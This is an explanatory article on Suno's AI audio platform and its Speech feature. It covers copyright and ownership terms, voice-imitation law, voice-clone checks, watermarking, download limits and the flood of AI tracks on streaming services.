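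Suno also screens lyrics for unauthorised use. One of its tools, Sentinel from the lyrics company Musixmatch, compares prompts and finished tracks with existing songs. Even if Suno runs Speech scripts through Sentinel, it might miss text copied from a picture book because it was built to recognise lyrics.

### Ownership and commercial use

Under the terms that took effect on 3 September 2026, Suno transfers any rights it owns in a track to the Pro or Premier subscriber who made it. Free users may use their tracks only for personal purposes and must credit Suno, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas. The ownership clause predates Speech, but it covers "Output" in general, not just songs.

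Suno can only transfer rights that exist, and an AI-generated track may have very few. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone does not give its author copyright in the result. If a user supplies a poem, the words remain protected, but the generated reading and music probably are not. If the user types only "a story about a fox who is afraid of the dark", someone else may be free to copy the whole track, including the story.

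Users also give Suno rights in what they submit. ConductAtlas describes a permanent, irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute it. The spring version of the terms explicitly allowed Suno to train its models on submissions. A poet with an unpublished manuscript has reason to think carefully before pasting it in, even though the poet would still own it.

### Imitating a real voice

Copyright protects a recording of someone speaking, but not the sound of their voice. In the United States, most protection for the voice comes from state law.

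Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a recognisable voice whether the audio is real or simulated. It also allows claims against companies that distribute a tool made primarily to imitate particular people without permission. Generated speech has many uses besides imitation, so a user who publishes an imitation would be easier to sue under this law than Suno would be.

California law has protected famous voices for much longer. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial after Midler turned the job down. A federal appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful under California law.

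New York requires written consent to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade. In July 2025 a federal judge there let two voice actors sue Lovo, an AI speech company they accused of selling clones of their voices, under this law. The judge rejected their argument that the clones infringed copyright in their original recordings. The case is more relevant to Speech than the disputes over singers are, because the actors were not famous and earned their living from ordinary narration.

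These laws make an imitation much riskier in an advertisement or a product for sale than in a private joke. A podcaster who sells sponsorship around an imitation of a famous actor would face more legal risk than someone who sends the same imitation to a friend.

Suno's rules are strictest for Voices, its feature for singing with a cloned voice. According to ConductAtlas, Suno's terms allow users to clone only their own voice, and Suno can remove a clone. To create a clone, the user reads out a random phrase, which Suno compares with their voice sample, and ticks a box confirming that they have the rights to the voice. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* described the phrase check at the launch in March. Voices is available only to adults and only in some countries.

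The random phrase stops someone from using an existing clip of a celebrity, because the clip won't contain the right words. It might not stop someone who uses another program to clone the celebrity's voice and read the phrase. Suno has not published how often the check fails.

According to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, only the owner of a cloned voice can make new songs directly with it, but if the owner shares a song and allows remixes, other people's versions can include the voice.

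Voices still appears to be only for songs, since Suno's instructions ask for lyrics and a musical style. In Speech, users describe the voice in words, so there is no voice sample to compare with a spoken phrase.

Users may still be able to imitate a real person by describing them. Brody told Axios in September that Suno blocks prompts that directly ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist. He was talking about music, three weeks before Speech launched, and Suno has not said whether it also blocks requests for politicians, actors or newsreaders. Blocking names would not be enough, because a request for "a hushed, elderly English naturalist, full of wonder at a beetle" names nobody, yet many listeners would think of the same broadcaster.

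A fake spoken recording can do more direct harm than a fake song, since it can make someone appear to confess or plead for money. The soundtrack makes Speech a poor tool for this, because few people would believe an emergency call with music behind it. But someone could try to remove the music with separation software.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

On 6 August 2026 Shulman announced that Suno would adopt audio watermarking and fingerprinting in the coming weeks. A watermark is a faint pattern added to the sound that software can detect but people are not meant to hear. Software calculates a fingerprint from features the recording already has, such as which frequencies are loudest at each moment, and looks for a match in a database.

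Heavy editing or compression can damage a watermark, although Shulman said Suno's would resist tampering. A fingerprint helps only if Suno has stored one for that track and the platform can search the database.

Suno designed the plan around songs and the companies that distribute them. Suno has not said whether Speech tracks carry a watermark or have their fingerprints stored, though there is no obvious technical obstacle to either, since Speech tracks are also audio. A watermark would help someone who receives a suspicious clip in a group chat only if they had a tool to read it.

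### Download limits

Since 3 September, Suno has also limited how many songs people can take off its platform. The company later added a Platinum plan for $120 a month, which Blake Crosley includes in his list of limits:

| Plan | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Free | Up to 7 in total for older accounts; occasional trials for newer ones |
| Pro | 20 a month |
| Premier | 60 a month |
| Platinum | 120 a month |

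Subscribers can buy more downloads. Downloading the same song again, or its separate layers, does not count as another download, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Listening and link sharing on Suno remain unlimited, so a parent can play a bedtime story in the app without downloading it.

The limits also determine who can sell a track, because the new terms bar subscribers from commercial use of anything they have not downloaded through an approved channel. A Pro subscriber can make 500 songs a month but release only 20 of them without paying extra.

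It is unclear whether a Speech track counts toward the song download limit. Suno wrote its rules in August, before Speech existed, and they refer to "songs" and "all music on Suno". The ban on selling tracks that have not been downloaded applies to "Output", so it probably covers Speech too. If Speech tracks do count toward the limit, the 20 downloads on a Pro plan would not be enough for a month of a daily meditation podcast.

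### The flood of AI audio

The main complaint about mass production is that it leaves less money for everyone else. Music streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue according to how many plays each track gets, so someone who uploads thousands of cheap AI tracks can collect a share, especially by using bots to play them.

According to PayAuthors, the labels' second complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the 12 months to September 2025, though some may not have been made with AI.

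However, uploads are a poor measure of lost income because many tracks have almost no listeners. Blake Crosley notes that Michael Nash, a senior executive at Universal, said there was no indication that AI was diluting royalties enough to materially affect the company's revenue. Losses too small to matter to a company that large could still hurt an independent musician.

Suno says in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that limiting downloads will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music" while everyone else can carry on creating and sharing. Watermarks should help distributors spot Suno tracks before they reach streaming services. Distributors have a reason to check because Spotify charges them €10 a month for each track with flagrant fake streaming.

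The limits would slow down a casual spammer, but a determined one could pay $30 a month for Premier, which allows unlimited exports from Suno Studio. If all two million subscribers were on Pro, they could still download a total of 40 million songs a month.

Speech could add to the flood of AI-generated audio, because sleep stories and meditations are easy to produce in bulk. People often play them for hours and may not care who made them. According to Blake Crosley, Suno's chatbot connection can also create Speech tracks. This could make it easier to generate them in batches, although each track presumably still uses credits.

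Suno's safeguards may work less well for spoken-word tracks than for songs. Musicians normally reach Spotify through a distributor that can check for a watermark and pass on a fine. Podcasters can publish through a hosting service or their own website, without a music distributor.
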